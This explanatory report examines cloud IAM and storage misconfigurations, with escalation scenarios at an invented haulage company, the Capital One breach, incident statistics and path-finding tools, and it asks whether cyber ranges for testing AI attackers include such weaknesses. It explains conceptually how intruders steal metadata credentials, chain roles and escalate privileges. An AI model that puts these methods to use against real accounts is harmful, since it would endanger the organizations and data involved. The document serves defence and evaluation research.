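# Cloud identity and storage misconfigurations in real organizations, and whether cyber ranges for AI attackers include them

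## What is a cloud misconfiguration?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software that a provider runs in its own data centers. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. An organization opens an account with a provider, and its staff and programs send requests over the internet to create machines, store files and give each other access. A cloud misconfiguration is a setting in that account that the organization chose or left in place, and that gives more access than the organization intended. For example, a setting might let any stranger open a folder of invoices, or let a website program delete the company's backups.

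In both cases the provider's software works correctly but enforces the wrong settings, so a software update does not fix a misconfiguration. An outsider often cannot tell that one exists, because many organizations publish folders on purpose, and a public folder is a mistake only if its owner meant to keep it private.

### Requests, identities and credentials

AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines a cloud service's control plane as the administrative interfaces customers use to create, read, change, list and delete resources. Launching a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on the provider's hardware) and creating a bucket (a named container for files in cloud storage) are both control plane actions. The data plane does the daily work of the service, such as running the virtual machine and moving files in and out of the bucket.

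Both planes of a storage service are normally reachable over the internet. In Azure, all customers of the standard public service send their control plane requests to the same web address, according to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*. Unlike an office network, the control plane has no inside protected by a firewall. The service keeps strangers out of a company's account by checking who sent each request and whether that identity is allowed to perform the requested action on that resource.

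Identity and access management, or IAM, is the system that checks whether a request is allowed. Administrators write policies, which are short structured documents listing who may do what, and attach them to identities or resources. If someone tries to upload a file to a bucket and no policy permits it, the upload fails. Administrators also use policies to make buckets public. Google Cloud's *IAM principals* lists an identifier for anyone on the internet, signed in or not. If an administrator grants that identifier permission to read a bucket, anyone can read the files in it.

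Policies can be hard to read even for the people who wrote them. In Google Cloud, resources sit inside projects, projects inside folders, and folders inside an organization, and a permission granted at one level also applies to everything below it. According to Google Cloud, an administrator who wants to know who can open a bucket has to combine the bucket's policies with those on every level above it. If someone grants a permission at too high a level for convenience, they can open hundreds of resources.

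The providers use the word "role" differently. In Azure and Google Cloud, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to a person or program. In AWS, a role is an identity that has permissions but no password or key of its own. A person, a program or another role can take it on temporarily, and a person who does so sets aside their own permissions in the meantime. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a permissions policy lists what the role may do, and a trust policy lists who may take it on. From here on, "role" has the AWS meaning, which is more useful for following an intruder. Managed identities in Azure and service accounts in Google Cloud serve a similar purpose for programs.

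| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | EC2 instance | Virtual Machine | Compute Engine instance |
| Container for files | S3 bucket | Blob Storage container | Cloud Storage bucket |
| Identity that a program uses | IAM role | Managed identity | Service account |
| Set of permissions | Permissions policy | Role definition | Role |
| Long-lived secret for a program | Access key | Client secret | Service account key |
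| Source of a machine's temporary credentials | Instance Metadata Service | Instance Metadata Service | Metadata server |

To send a request, a program must prove which identity it is using, and there are two kinds of proof. An access key consists of an identifier and a secret, which the program uses to sign its requests. It works until someone revokes it. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* warns that a customer who lets the wrong person get a key may give that person "permanent access" to the account. Unless the customer has added restrictions, a copied key works from any computer with an internet connection.

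A temporary credential serves the same purpose but expires. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives its lifetime as a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS rejects requests made with it. A program can request a new one when needed, so nobody has to store a lasting secret in its files.

A program on a cloud machine can obtain its first credential without a stored secret by using the metadata service, an address it can reach from inside the machine. AWS's *Use credentials for Amazon EC2 instance metadata* describes how the customer attaches a role to the machine, and software running there queries the metadata to receive temporary credentials for that role. This removes the risk of a forgotten key, but the credentials are available to every application on the machine, so an intruder who controls one of those applications may obtain them too. Expiry limits how long a stolen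 copy works, but an intruder who is still on the machine may fetch fresh credentials.

### Who is responsible for the setting

Cloud providers and their customers share the work of security. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical computer among many customers. A customer who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system and configure its firewall. With S3, the file storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer classifies the data, chooses how to encrypt it and sets the permissions.

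The split of responsibilities between provider and customer depends on the type of service, but the customer must always manage access. Google Cloud tells customers that they remain responsible for their access policies and data whatever they rent. Microsoft similarly always leaves data, endpoints (the devices people work on), accounts and access management to the customer. An organization that moves to the cloud hands over chores such as replacing disks and guarding the server room, but it must still decide who may do what, now in an unfamiliar system with many settings.

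According to the providers' own manuals, customers grant excessive permissions for ordinary reasons. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* notes that people who create a role for an application sometimes grant more permissions than it requires, and recommends a tool that drafts a narrower policy based on logs of what the role has used. Google Cloud still offers "basic roles" with very broad permissions, which it considers useful for testing but advises against in production. A developer may grant broad permissions to get a program working quickly, and because nothing fails afterward, nobody has a reason to trim them.

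Misconfiguration is distinct from two other causes of break-ins, software flaws and stolen passwords. A software flaw is an error in code, which the provider has to fix in its own systems and the customer has to fix in the programs it installs. A stolen password can let an attacker in even when every setting is correct. The US National Security Agency (NSA) drew similar distinctions in guidance published in January 2020. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Offers Guidance on Mitigating Cloud Flaws*, the agency called misconfiguration the most widespread class of weakness and the one that takes the least skill to exploit, while it rated flaws in the systems that separate one customer from another as rare and difficult to exploit. The NSA's categories don't exactly match the ones used here, because its "poor access control" class includes both weak authorization methods and software vulnerabilities.

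Redmond Magazine's *NSA Updates Cloud Security Guidance* (2020) reported that Microsoft publicized an Azure misconfiguration on the same date that appears on the NSA guidance. The misconfiguration had exposed 250 million technical support accounts in one of Microsoft's own databases, so even a cloud provider can misconfigure its own cloud.

Google Cloud goes further than the NSA and asserts that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration. The claim may be right, but Google supports it only with a Cloud Security Alliance report that ranks misconfiguration third among cloud threats, which doesn't show what share of breaches it causes. As a cloud provider, Google also has some interest in the claim, since customers are responsible for misconfigurations. Many break-ins also have more than one cause. For example, a thief who steals a password can do whatever that account is allowed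 to do, so the damage depends on permissions that an administrator set years earlier.

### Two break-ins at one company

Brindle Freight is an invented haulage company with 400 employees. Its office has laptops, a file server and Active Directory, which is Microsoft's directory of an organization's users, computers and permissions. Active Directory runs on servers called domain controllers, which the other office computers use to confirm who is signing in. Brindle also has an AWS account, which holds its booking website, its payroll program and several buckets of documents, and it uses Microsoft's online email. Staff sign in to their laptops and email with the same account. This is a hybrid identity arrangement, in which the office directory and a cloud directory share accounts or trust each other's sign-ins. Brindle's cloud directory is Microsoft's Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory.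 AWS supports such links too, and can issue temporary credentials to people who have signed in through their employer's Active Directory.

Brindle has four weaknesses. The role on the booking website's machine is over-privileged, meaning it has permissions it doesn't need. It can take on other roles in the AWS account, although the website only needs to read and write one bucket. A bucket of scanned delivery notes is open to the public because an employee opened it to share files with a customer and never closed it. An access key that Brindle created for a contractor in 2019 still works, years after the contractor left. The server that copies staff accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID has powerful permissions in both, so an intruder who controls it can move from the office network into the cloud.

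Suppose first that the intruder starts in the office, where an employee opens a malicious attachment and the intruder gains control of her laptop. A technician repaired that laptop last week, and traces of his sign-in remain in its memory. The intruder can use them to pose as the technician and get onto the file server, which he administers. A senior administrator has signed in to that server, and her account has access to the domain controller. Whoever controls the domain controller can sign in as anyone and reach practically every computer in the directory. The intruder has taken over three machines in turn, and each move required a network route to the next machine, an account with access to it and a way to run programs on it. Brindle's security software might also have detected the intruder on any of the three.

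In the AWS account, the intruder exploits a software flaw in the booking website to take control of the website program, then gets the temporary credentials of the machine's role from the metadata service. After that, the intruder can send requests to the AWS control plane from a computer at home. Because the credentials are genuine, the control plane accepts the requests as coming from the website.

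The intruder next takes on the payroll program's role. To take on a role, an identity must have permission to do so, and the role's trust policy must admit that identity. The website's role has the permission because it is over-privileged, and the payroll program's role admits it because someone at Brindle wrote the trust policy to admit any identity in the account. Moving from one role to another in this way is called role chaining, a normal AWS feature that many customers use every day. AWS now treats the intruder's requests as the payroll program's, and the intruder copies the salary files from their bucket. This is one form of privilege escalation, which means using permissions one already has to gain greater ones.

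AWS limits a chained session to one hour, while a session in a role assumed directly can last up to twelve. An hour is enough time to copy files, and an intruder whose first credentials are still valid can repeat the step. The intruder has taken Brindle's payroll data while controlling only one machine, and would not have needed to control any if the break-in had started from the contractor's old access key. Security software on Brindle's virtual machines would have had little or nothing to detect. The main trace would be in the log of control plane requests, which helps only if someone at Brindle reads it.

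The two kinds of intrusion differ in degree. Office intruders also collect identities, and the first one got past the laptop only because of the technician's account. Cloud accounts also contain networks of virtual machines, which an intruder can move across as in an office. But a stolen office identity gives access to particular machines, which the intruder must still reach through the network, while a stolen cloud identity gives access to an interface that the intruder can use from anywhere to create machines, rewrite permissions and delete storage. A cloud account has no domain controller to capture, and the nearest equivalent is an identity with an administrator's permissions.

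The difference matters for judging how well AI systems can attack. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next. Researchers measure how well agents attack by running them in a cyber range, a network of machines and services built for practising or testing attacks without harming anyone. In a range modelled on Brindle's office, an agent has to find a path from a laptop to a domain controller. It never has to work out which role trusts which, or notice that a key from 2019 still gives access to the account. Do the ranges used to test AI agents contain the weaknesses of real cloud accounts? If not, how inaccurate are the results as a measure of the danger to a company like Brindle?

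## Who counts these weaknesses, and what do the counts mean?

We can't judge whether a cyber range resembles a real cloud account without knowing what real accounts contain, and nobody publishes a full census of them. The available figures come from security companies that monitor their customers' accounts, researchers who scan the internet from outside, government auditors, and investigators who record how break-ins began. Each would see something different at Brindle Freight.

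A security company hired by Brindle would get permission to read the settings of Brindle's AWS account. It would find the website's over-privileged role, the public bucket and the contractor's key from 2019, and add them to its posture data, the records such companies keep of their customers' settings. But it couldn't tell whether Brindle meant the bucket to be public, and it couldn't see the settings of any account Brindle had forgotten to connect.

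A researcher scanning from outside tries web addresses and likely bucket names and notes which ones respond. This method can cover companies that have never bought a security product, and it would find Brindle's delivery notes if the researcher guessed the bucket's name. It can't list roles, trust policies or unused keys, because seeing those requires access to the account.

A government auditor can interview staff and hire people to attempt a break-in, but an audit covers one organization and can take years. An incident investigator comes to Brindle only after a break-in. They may learn which weakness the intruder used, but they never see the companies that had the same weakness and were not harmed.

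### What Datadog measures

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, publishes a yearly study of its customers' cloud settings. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, covers a sample of thousands of organizations that use AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. All of them are customers of Datadog's infrastructure monitoring, log or cloud security products, and most of the data date from September 2026.

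The study uses settings and logs, so it doesn't depend on what companies say about themselves. Datadog also publishes the definitions behind its counts, in some cases including the log search it ran. For example, it studied how people sign in to AWS by searching the logs for sign-in events and sorting them by type of identity. It found that 63% of organizations use only sign-in through a central employee account, up from 55% in 2024. Datadog sells security products, so it has a reason to make the cloud look dangerous, but the study also reports improvements like this one.

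The bigger doubt concerns the sample. Companies that pay for monitoring may look after their accounts better than others, but they may also be larger, with more machines and more old settings to go wrong. Datadog doesn't publish the exact number of organizations or their sizes, so a reader can't tell which bias is stronger.

The group behind each percentage also changes from one finding to the next. Datadog reports that 54% of organizations that use GitHub Actions to install new software in AWS automatically rely only on short-lived credentials to do so. Its figures on old AWS access keys cover only users with at least one working key. If a user has several, Datadog counts the oldest, so someone with a key from 2019 and another from last month appears once, with the 2019 date.

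Changes in definition can also distort comparisons between years. A data perimeter is a rule that rejects requests from outside an organization's trusted accounts or networks, even when the credentials are valid. It would stop Brindle's intruder from using stolen credentials at home. Datadog found data perimeters at 55% of organizations in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. But Datadog mentions that the new edition counts several kinds of rule that AWS introduced in August 2025, so some of the rise may come from a broader definition.

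### Organizations or resources?

Many published figures give the percentage of organizations that have at least one public bucket, old key or over-privileged role. That percentage depends heavily on how many buckets, keys and roles the organizations have.

Suppose that each resource independently has the same chance *p* of being misconfigured. The chance that a company with *n* resources has no misconfigurations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it has at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a company with 20 resources has an 18% chance of at least one misconfiguration, while an equally careful company with 200 resources has an 87% chance.

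| Resources in the company | Chance of at least one, if 1% are misconfigured | Chance of at least one, if 0.1% are misconfigured |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

The share of organizations with at least one instance of a weakness largely measures how big they are. A company with 200 resources has to be ten times as careful as a company with 20 to have the same chance of being counted. In a sample of large companies, almost any weakness will affect most of them.

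Real mistakes aren't independent, though. An engineer who sets up 50 machines from one template gives all 50 the same settings. AWS offers a stricter version of its metadata service, which makes a machine's credentials harder to steal. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), organizations on average required the stricter version on 47% of their machines, but only 32% of all machines required it. The second figure is lower because it gives more weight to organizations with many machines, which required the stricter version less often.

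In the same data, 22% of organizations required the stricter version on none of their machines and 23% required it on all of them. If each machine independently had a 32% chance of requiring it, a company with 20 machines would have less than one chance in 2,000 of requiring it on none. Some of the 22% may own only a few machines, but a split this wide suggests companies tend to treat all their machines alike. When mistakes cluster like this, fewer companies have at least one than the formula predicts, and the companies that have any have more of them. In the extreme case, where 1% of companies misconfigure everything and the rest misconfigure nothing, 1% of resources are misconfigured and 1% of companies have a problem, whatever their size.

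Datadog's 2026 study measures a different risk both by organization and by application. Programs include ready-made components from other developers, and attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new version of one. Datadog found versions less than a day old at 60% of organizations but in 21% of cloud applications, so most organizations take this risk even though most applications avoid it. If each application independently had a 21% chance of using such a version, a company with four applications would have about a 60% chance of using at least one.

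Counting "at least one" can also make organizations look safer than they are. Datadog counts an organization as having a data perimeter if any statement in the policies it examined contains one of the relevant conditions, so one protected bucket among hundreds could be enough. Only 2.3% of organizations set such rules through the type of AWS policy that limits whole accounts, which is a better indicator of how many are well protected than the 55% figure.

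For some weaknesses, the organization is still the right unit to count, because an intruder needs only one. A large AWS customer usually has several accounts, with one management account in charge of the others. Datadog found that 14% of organizations run virtual machines in the management account, up from 9% in 2025. An intruder who takes over one of those machines may be able to take over the whole organization, almost regardless of how many machines it runs elsewhere.

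The definition of a weakness can change the result even more than the unit does. Unit 42, security company Palo Alto Networks' research and incident response group, found excessive permissions on 99% of the 680,000 cloud identities it examined, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026). It counted permissions unused for 60 days as excessive. In 2024 Datadog looked only for particular dangerous permissions and found them on about 18% of AWS virtual machines. Both counts are valid, but Datadog's is more useful for judging what an intruder could do with a typical machine.

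### What government auditors found

Inspectors general are independent watchdogs inside US government departments. They sell no security products, and they examine organizations that didn't volunteer. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has run a series of cloud audits. Its *HHS Cloud Infrastructure as a Service Security Audits* lists four bodies for the series: the Office of the Secretary (the department's head office), the Administration for Children and Families, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

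In *HHS Office of the Secretary Needs to Improve Key Security Controls*, HHS OIG examined whether the Office of the Secretary knew which cloud systems it had and protected them as federal rules require. The auditors reviewed the office's inventory and policies, then checked its settings with a network vulnerability scanner and a cloud security assessment tool. In June and July 2022, a contractor, Breakpoint Labs, tried to break into selected systems under rules agreed in advance. HHS OIG also ran two phishing campaigns, sending deceptive emails to a limited number of staff and users to see how they would respond.

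The HIPAA Journal's *HHS-OIG Tells HHS to Improve Cloud Security Controls* reported that the auditors found an incomplete inventory of cloud systems, security controls that the office had misconfigured, and security officers who lacked the skills to protect the systems. The gaps could have given attackers access to sensitive data and unauthorized control, according to SC Media's *HHS audit finds serious gaps in cloud security at agency office*. The cause, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Data Stored in HHS Cloud Environment at Risk of Compromise, OIG Says*, was that the people responsible for the systems had failed to identify them as cloud systems.

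At the Administration for Children and Families, the auditors combined tests from inside and outside the network with a review of policies, settings and inventory. *Looking in the Mirror*, a summary of the audit by the law firm BakerHostetler, reports 19 security control deficiencies. While trying to break in, the auditors also found cloud-hosted websites that were missing from the agency's inventory. According to HealthLeaders, the agency hadn't adequately tested its cloud systems and web applications with the techniques an attacker might use.

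Posture data probably leaves out systems like those missing websites, because a monitoring product reads only the accounts that a customer connects to it, and a customer is unlikely to connect a system it has forgotten. Forgotten systems may well be worse configured than the rest, since nobody maintains them. If so, counts like Datadog's are too low for the customers it covers, and nobody can tell from the counts alone by how much.

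We can't calculate a rate from these audits alone, because they cover two offices of one department and the auditors attacked only selected systems. A single "deficiency" might also concern one setting or a thousand. The evidence is old too, since HHS OIG published the head office findings about two years after the tests. It recommended that the head office use cloud assessment tools to find misconfigurations, correct weak controls promptly and assign qualified security officers. OIG's tracking page listed these recommendations as open and unimplemented, with updates due in August and September 2025, so the head office still had work to do three years after the 2022 test.

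### How break-ins begin

A weakness can be common without causing many break-ins. An old access key may go unexploited for years because no attacker finds it, while a rare software flaw may let attackers into thousands of companies within a week. Researchers have to start from incidents to learn what causes break-ins.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) says that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the second half of 2025 began with a software vulnerability. Datadog's 2026 study cites this figure, crediting Google Cloud, but gives the period as the first half of 2026. Google labels each edition with the half-year in which it appears, so the "H1 2026" edition covers the previous six months. That edition came out on 9 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* (2026). The figure covers only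 incidents in Google Cloud, and Google cautions that they are a subset of the activity it observed.

The wrong date affects Datadog's argument because Datadog places the figure next to its account of a surge in reported software flaws since May 2026, which it attributes to AI models that are good at finding them. Attacks from 2025 can't show what happened after May 2026. Datadog's own data do show that the median cloud service went from 4 serious known flaws in February 2026 to 16 in November, but Datadog didn't count how many of those flaws attackers used.

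Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) gives the shares for the first half of 2025. In the table, remote code execution means an attacker can make a program run commands they choose.

| How the intruder got in (Google Cloud incidents) | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or absent credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Exposed or compromised interface | 11.8% | 4.9% |
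| Software flaw allowing remote code execution | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| Other software vulnerability | No separate figure | 30.9% |
| Leaked credentials | 2.9% | No separate figure |
| Other | 5.9% (remainder) | 2.5% |

Google also reported that misconfiguration had fallen by 4.9% since the second half of 2024. If that means percentage points, the earlier share was 34.3%, and misconfiguration fell from about a third of incidents to about a fifth in a year.

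Google compares the 44.5% for software with 2.9% six months earlier, which overstates the change. The 2.9% covers only remote code execution, which accounted for 13.6% in the second half of 2025. The other 30.9 percentage points of the 44.5% come from a category that the earlier breakdown didn't have. But even if the earlier breakdown's 5.9% remainder consisted entirely of software flaws, the software share would still have risen from under 9% to 44.5%. The increase is real unless Google previously filed many software flaws under other headings.

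The fall in misconfiguration's share is much less certain. All the shares for the first half of 2025 could come from as few as 34 incidents, and those for the second half from as few as 81. With those totals, misconfiguration would have started 10 incidents in the first half and 17 in the second, so the number of cases would have risen while the share fell. A difference in share of this size between two such small groups could easily be chance. Larger totals would also fit the percentages, and would make the fall more convincing.

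Google suggests that its safer default settings have closed the easy routes and pushed attackers toward software flaws. That may be part of the explanation, though Google has an interest in promoting it. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, warned against a different explanation, that AI is producing more unknown flaws for attackers to use. He wrote in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct". One possible answer is React2Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for building websites. Within about 48 hours of its disclosure, attackers were using it to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on other people's machines. If the total number of incidents was small, one flaw like this could account for much of the jump.

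The same Google report also has figures that point the other way. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigates break-ins for clients on any provider's cloud. Of its cases from the second half of 2025 that involved major cloud platforms or online software, 83% began with an identity problem, 7% with misconfiguration and 2% with a software vulnerability. The identity cases included deceptive phone calls and emails (31%), abuse of a trusted outside company's access (21%) and stolen credentials (21%).

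The two sets of figures describe different victims. A company is likely to call Mandiant after a serious theft, and intruders went after data in 73% of Mandiant's cases. Many of those thefts were from online services such as Salesforce, where the customer has no server to patch and the intruder needs someone's account. Google Cloud's figures include attackers who search the internet for any machine with a known flaw and use it to mine cryptocurrency. An organization worried about customer records should probably give more weight to Mandiant's figures, and one that runs many public websites should also pay attention to Google Cloud's.

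Other investigators mostly agree with Mandiant. Unit 42's 2026 report covers more than 750 cases, including break-ins outside the cloud. Attackers first gained access through identity techniques in 65% of these cases and through software vulnerabilities in 22%, according to Help Net Security. The security company Darktrace reported that attackers continued to shift from software flaws to identities in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026). Google Cloud saw the opposite trend among its customers half a year earlier. Expert surveys can't settle the disagreement, because they measure what specialists worry about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), for example, based its latest list of top cloud threats on a poll of more than 500 specialists about 23 issues.

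The categories overlap too. Google Cloud counts "weak or absent credentials" and exposed interfaces separately from misconfiguration, but a customer who leaves a service without a password or opens an administration page to the whole internet has misconfigured it. Under the definition used here, misconfiguration started between 21% and 53% of Google Cloud's incidents in late 2025, depending on how many cases in those two categories qualify.

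Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category raises the same difficulty. In one case, an intruder entered a company's AWS environment in late 2025 with access keys that had probably first leaked in 2022. Mandiant accurately recorded stolen credentials as the cause, but the keys would have been useless to the intruder if the company had revoked them at any time in the intervening three years.

All these shares describe only how the intruder first got in. Unit 42 found that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations and provided the first access in 65%. Google Cloud would count the break-in at Brindle's AWS account as a software vulnerability because it began with a flaw in the booking website. Its figures would not include the over-privileged role and the trust policy that let the intruder reach the salary files.

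## How does an over-privileged role give an intruder control, and how common is it?

The flaw in Brindle's booking website gave the intruder control of one program. The website's role determined how much further they could go. If that role had been able to read and write only the website's own bucket, the intruder could have corrupted the bookings but could not have reached the salary files.

### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

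AWS refuses a request unless a policy allows it. A policy consists of statements, each of which specifies an effect (allow or deny), the actions it covers, the resources it applies to and, optionally, a condition that narrows it further (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024, *CloudLens*). Administrators can write patterns in place of exact names, so a single statement can allow every action on every bucket. Patterns are convenient, but they make it easy to grant far more access than anyone intended.

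A statement that denies an action overrides every statement that allows it. Customers can also set a permission boundary, which caps what one user or role can do, or an organization-wide limit, which caps what whole accounts can do. Neither grants any permissions. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, recommends organization-wide limits because developers can then manage permissions for their own projects while the organization blocks dangerous actions everywhere.

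When a permission comes from an identity's own policy, the rule is roughly:

permitted = (granted ∩ boundary ∩ organization limit) − denied

The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every list. If nobody has set a boundary or an organization-wide limit, that term drops out and only the grants and denials matter. AWS has further rules for policies on resources such as buckets, which can also grant access. Suppose Brindle had set both kinds of limit for its website's role:

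| Request from the website's role | Role's policy | Boundary | Organization-wide limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the website's bucket | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Create a new user | Allows | Doesn't allow | Allows | Refused |
| Delete the security logs | Allows | Allows | Denies | Refused |
| Read the payroll database | Doesn't allow | Allows | Allows | Refused |

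The limits would make a careless grant much less dangerous, because the intruder could not create a user even though the role's policy allows it. But most companies seem to make little use of the strongest limits. Datadog (2025) found that 86% of companies have several accounts within an AWS Organization, which lets a customer set organization-wide limits. Yet only 2.3% of organizations build data perimeters with limits on identities, and Datadog's 2026 study found only 0.4% using the equivalent limits on resources. Some companies may use these limits for purposes the study didn't count. The limits on identities also don't apply to an organization's management account, so running virtual machines there is even riskier.

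### How an intruder gains more permissions

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find the ways an identity can obtain permissions it doesn't have. Each way they found uses an ordinary administrative operation that some staff or programs need for their work, and none requires a flaw in AWS.

Intruders can gain control most directly by changing the policy of the identity they already have. If a role can attach any policy to itself, an intruder using it can become an administrator in one step, even if its other permissions are limited. Intruders can similarly gain permissions by adding themselves to a more powerful user group. An intruder who can create an access key for another user, or reset that user's password, can act as that user without changing anyone's policy. A permission boundary would still limit what the intruder could do, unless the policy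 also let them remove the boundary.

An intruder can also attach a stronger role to a machine they control. Whoever chooses the programs on a machine can use the machine's role, so AWS requires a separate permission to attach one, and a careful administrator limits that permission to specific roles. Ready-made policies can include this permission without making it obvious. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of a harmless-looking policy that AWS wrote for customers who use its software marketplace. Anyone who holds it can create a machine, attach a privileged role to it and gain full control of the account. Functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand, carry a similar risk, because an intruder who can rewrite a function's code can use the function's role.

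The third main way is to take on a role that trusts too many identities, as the intruder did with Brindle's payroll role. Either a narrower policy for the website's role or a narrower trust policy for the payroll role would have prevented this. Different teams often manage the two policies, and an engineer who sees that the payroll role trusts the whole account may assume that nobody outside payroll has permission to take it on.

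An intruder can do great harm without becoming an administrator. Kazdagli and colleagues describe a user who can write to a bucket of sensitive data and take on a role that manages encryption keys. With both permissions, an intruder can encrypt the company's files with a key that only the intruder controls, and then demand a ransom. The encryption happens inside AWS, so there is no large transfer of data for anyone to notice.

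### Two harmless-looking grants

Brindle's booking website slows down under the load every December, so Brindle's administrator lets the website's role create virtual machines. The new machines need a role to read the website's bucket, so he also lets the website's role attach roles to machines. He allows it to attach any role, rather than only the one they need, so he won't have to edit the policy if that role's name changes.

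The account also contains a maintenance role with administrator permissions. It trusts virtual machines because a nightly update program runs on one. An intruder who controls the website can now follow this path:

**Website's role → new machine → maintenance role → administrator permissions**

| Connection | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| Website's role → new machine | The website's role can create machines |
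| New machine → maintenance role | The website's role can attach any role, and the maintenance role trusts machines |
| Maintenance role → administrator permissions | The maintenance role's own policy grants them |

Someone reviewing the website's policy would see two grants with sensible explanations, and neither mentions administrators. To notice the danger, the reviewer would have to consider the two grants together and then find the maintenance role elsewhere in the account.

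The best single change is to limit the permission to attach any role so that it covers only the role the new machines need. The website can still add machines in December, but the intruder can no longer give a new machine the maintenance role. Removing the permission to create machines would also block this path, but it would slow the website and leave the permission to attach any role in place. If someone later let the website's role create functions, a similar path could open.

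### A web flaw and a broad role at Capital One

In 2019 an intruder stole more than 100 million customer records that the bank Capital One kept in AWS. Hu and Khurshid describe an attack much like the one on Brindle. The intruder controlled a virtual machine whose role had too many permissions, used it to take on a second role that could read files in S3, and copied the data.

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) attributes the intrusion to server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider trick a web application into sending requests for them. If the application sends a request to the machine's metadata service and returns the reply, the outsider receives the credentials of the machine's role. Datadog also quotes a letter to Amazon in which US Senator Ron Wyden noted that experts had "publicly speculated" that the intruder used this flaw, and asked whether that was the case.

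The details of the roles come second-hand from Hu and Khurshid, who cite a later academic analysis and Capital One's own account. But the role's permissions mattered whether the intruder needed one role or two. The web flaw exposed one machine's credentials, which gave access to millions of customer records. If the role had been able to read only the data its program needed, the same flaw would probably have caused a much smaller breach.

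AWS released the stricter version of its metadata service in 2019, but adoption was slow. Datadog found that 7% of AWS virtual machines required it in 2022 and 32% in 2024, and Tafani-Dereeper put the figure at about half in 2025. In Datadog's 2024 data, 70% of machines had used only the stricter version during the previous two weeks, so roughly another 38% could have required it without breaking anything.

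The stricter version doesn't protect a company if the intruder can run programs on the machine itself, as Brindle's could, because that intruder can request credentials in the approved way. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases.

### Why security tools miss these paths

Brindle's administrator could check his account by hand, because it contains only a few roles. A large company may have hundreds of identities and thousands of permissions, so it needs software to search for paths. Hu and Khurshid built a program called TAC to do this and compared it with three existing tools.

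TAC represents an AWS account as a graph whose points are users, groups, roles, machines and functions. A connection between two points means that the permissions of one can pass to the other. Some connections are already open, as when a user belongs to a group, and an identity with the right permission can open others.

TAC first passes permissions along all the open connections. If *P*(*e*) is the set of permissions that identity *e* holds, and a connection from *r* to *e* is open, TAC applies the rule

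*P*(*e*) ← *P*(*e*) ∪ *P*(*r*)

which adds everything *r* can do to what *e* can do. TAC repeats this until nothing changes. It then checks whether the identity that the intruder controls has a permission that would open a closed connection. If so, TAC opens the connection and passes permissions along it. When the intruder's identity acquires the permission that TAC was asked about, TAC reports the steps as an escalation path. At Brindle, the website's two grants would open a connection from the maintenance role to a new machine under the intruder's control, and administrator permissions would pass along it.

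The search always finishes, because an account contains a limited number of permissions and the sets only grow. It took less than 40 seconds on the larger of the two real accounts that Hu and Khurshid tested. Kazdagli and colleagues model the problem differently. Their program looks for the shortest sequence of actions that ends in an attack, and each identity can take on only one role in a plan. They prove that this version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The results don't conflict, because TAC doesn't look for the shortest path and lets an identity accumulate the permissions of several roles. Letting permissions accumulate is reasonable for an intruder who keeps earlier credentials and can reuse them while they remain valid.

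It is hard to know which AWS operations can pass permissions from one type of identity to another. Hu and Khurshid went through the documentation by hand and wrote 219 templates, each covering operations that can do this. 149 of the templates concern delegation, where an intruder gets one AWS service to change the permissions of something else. For example, someone who can update the template a company uses to build its systems may be able to give a function a role with more permissions. An administrator who looked only for operations that edit policies would miss this.

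Existing tools detect far fewer ways to gain control. Pacu, which security testers use to attack AWS accounts with the owner's consent, recognizes 21 known patterns. Cloudsplaining also relies on a fixed list. PMapper graphs which users and roles can become which others, but leaves out delegation, changes to a function's code and the creation of new credentials for someone else.

To compare the tools, Hu and Khurshid needed many accounts with known escalation paths. The only public collection had 31, averaging two identities or other entities each. In a later revision of the paper, they used OpenAI's language model gpt-5.4-mini to generate 2,500 fictional organizations with flawed permissions, and checked every path by hand. They used 2,000 of these to train a second version of TAC and kept 500 for testing. They also obtained two real configurations from a cloud security startup.

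| Tool | Paths missed in 500 invented accounts | Paths missed in 31 public examples | Paths missed in 2 real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

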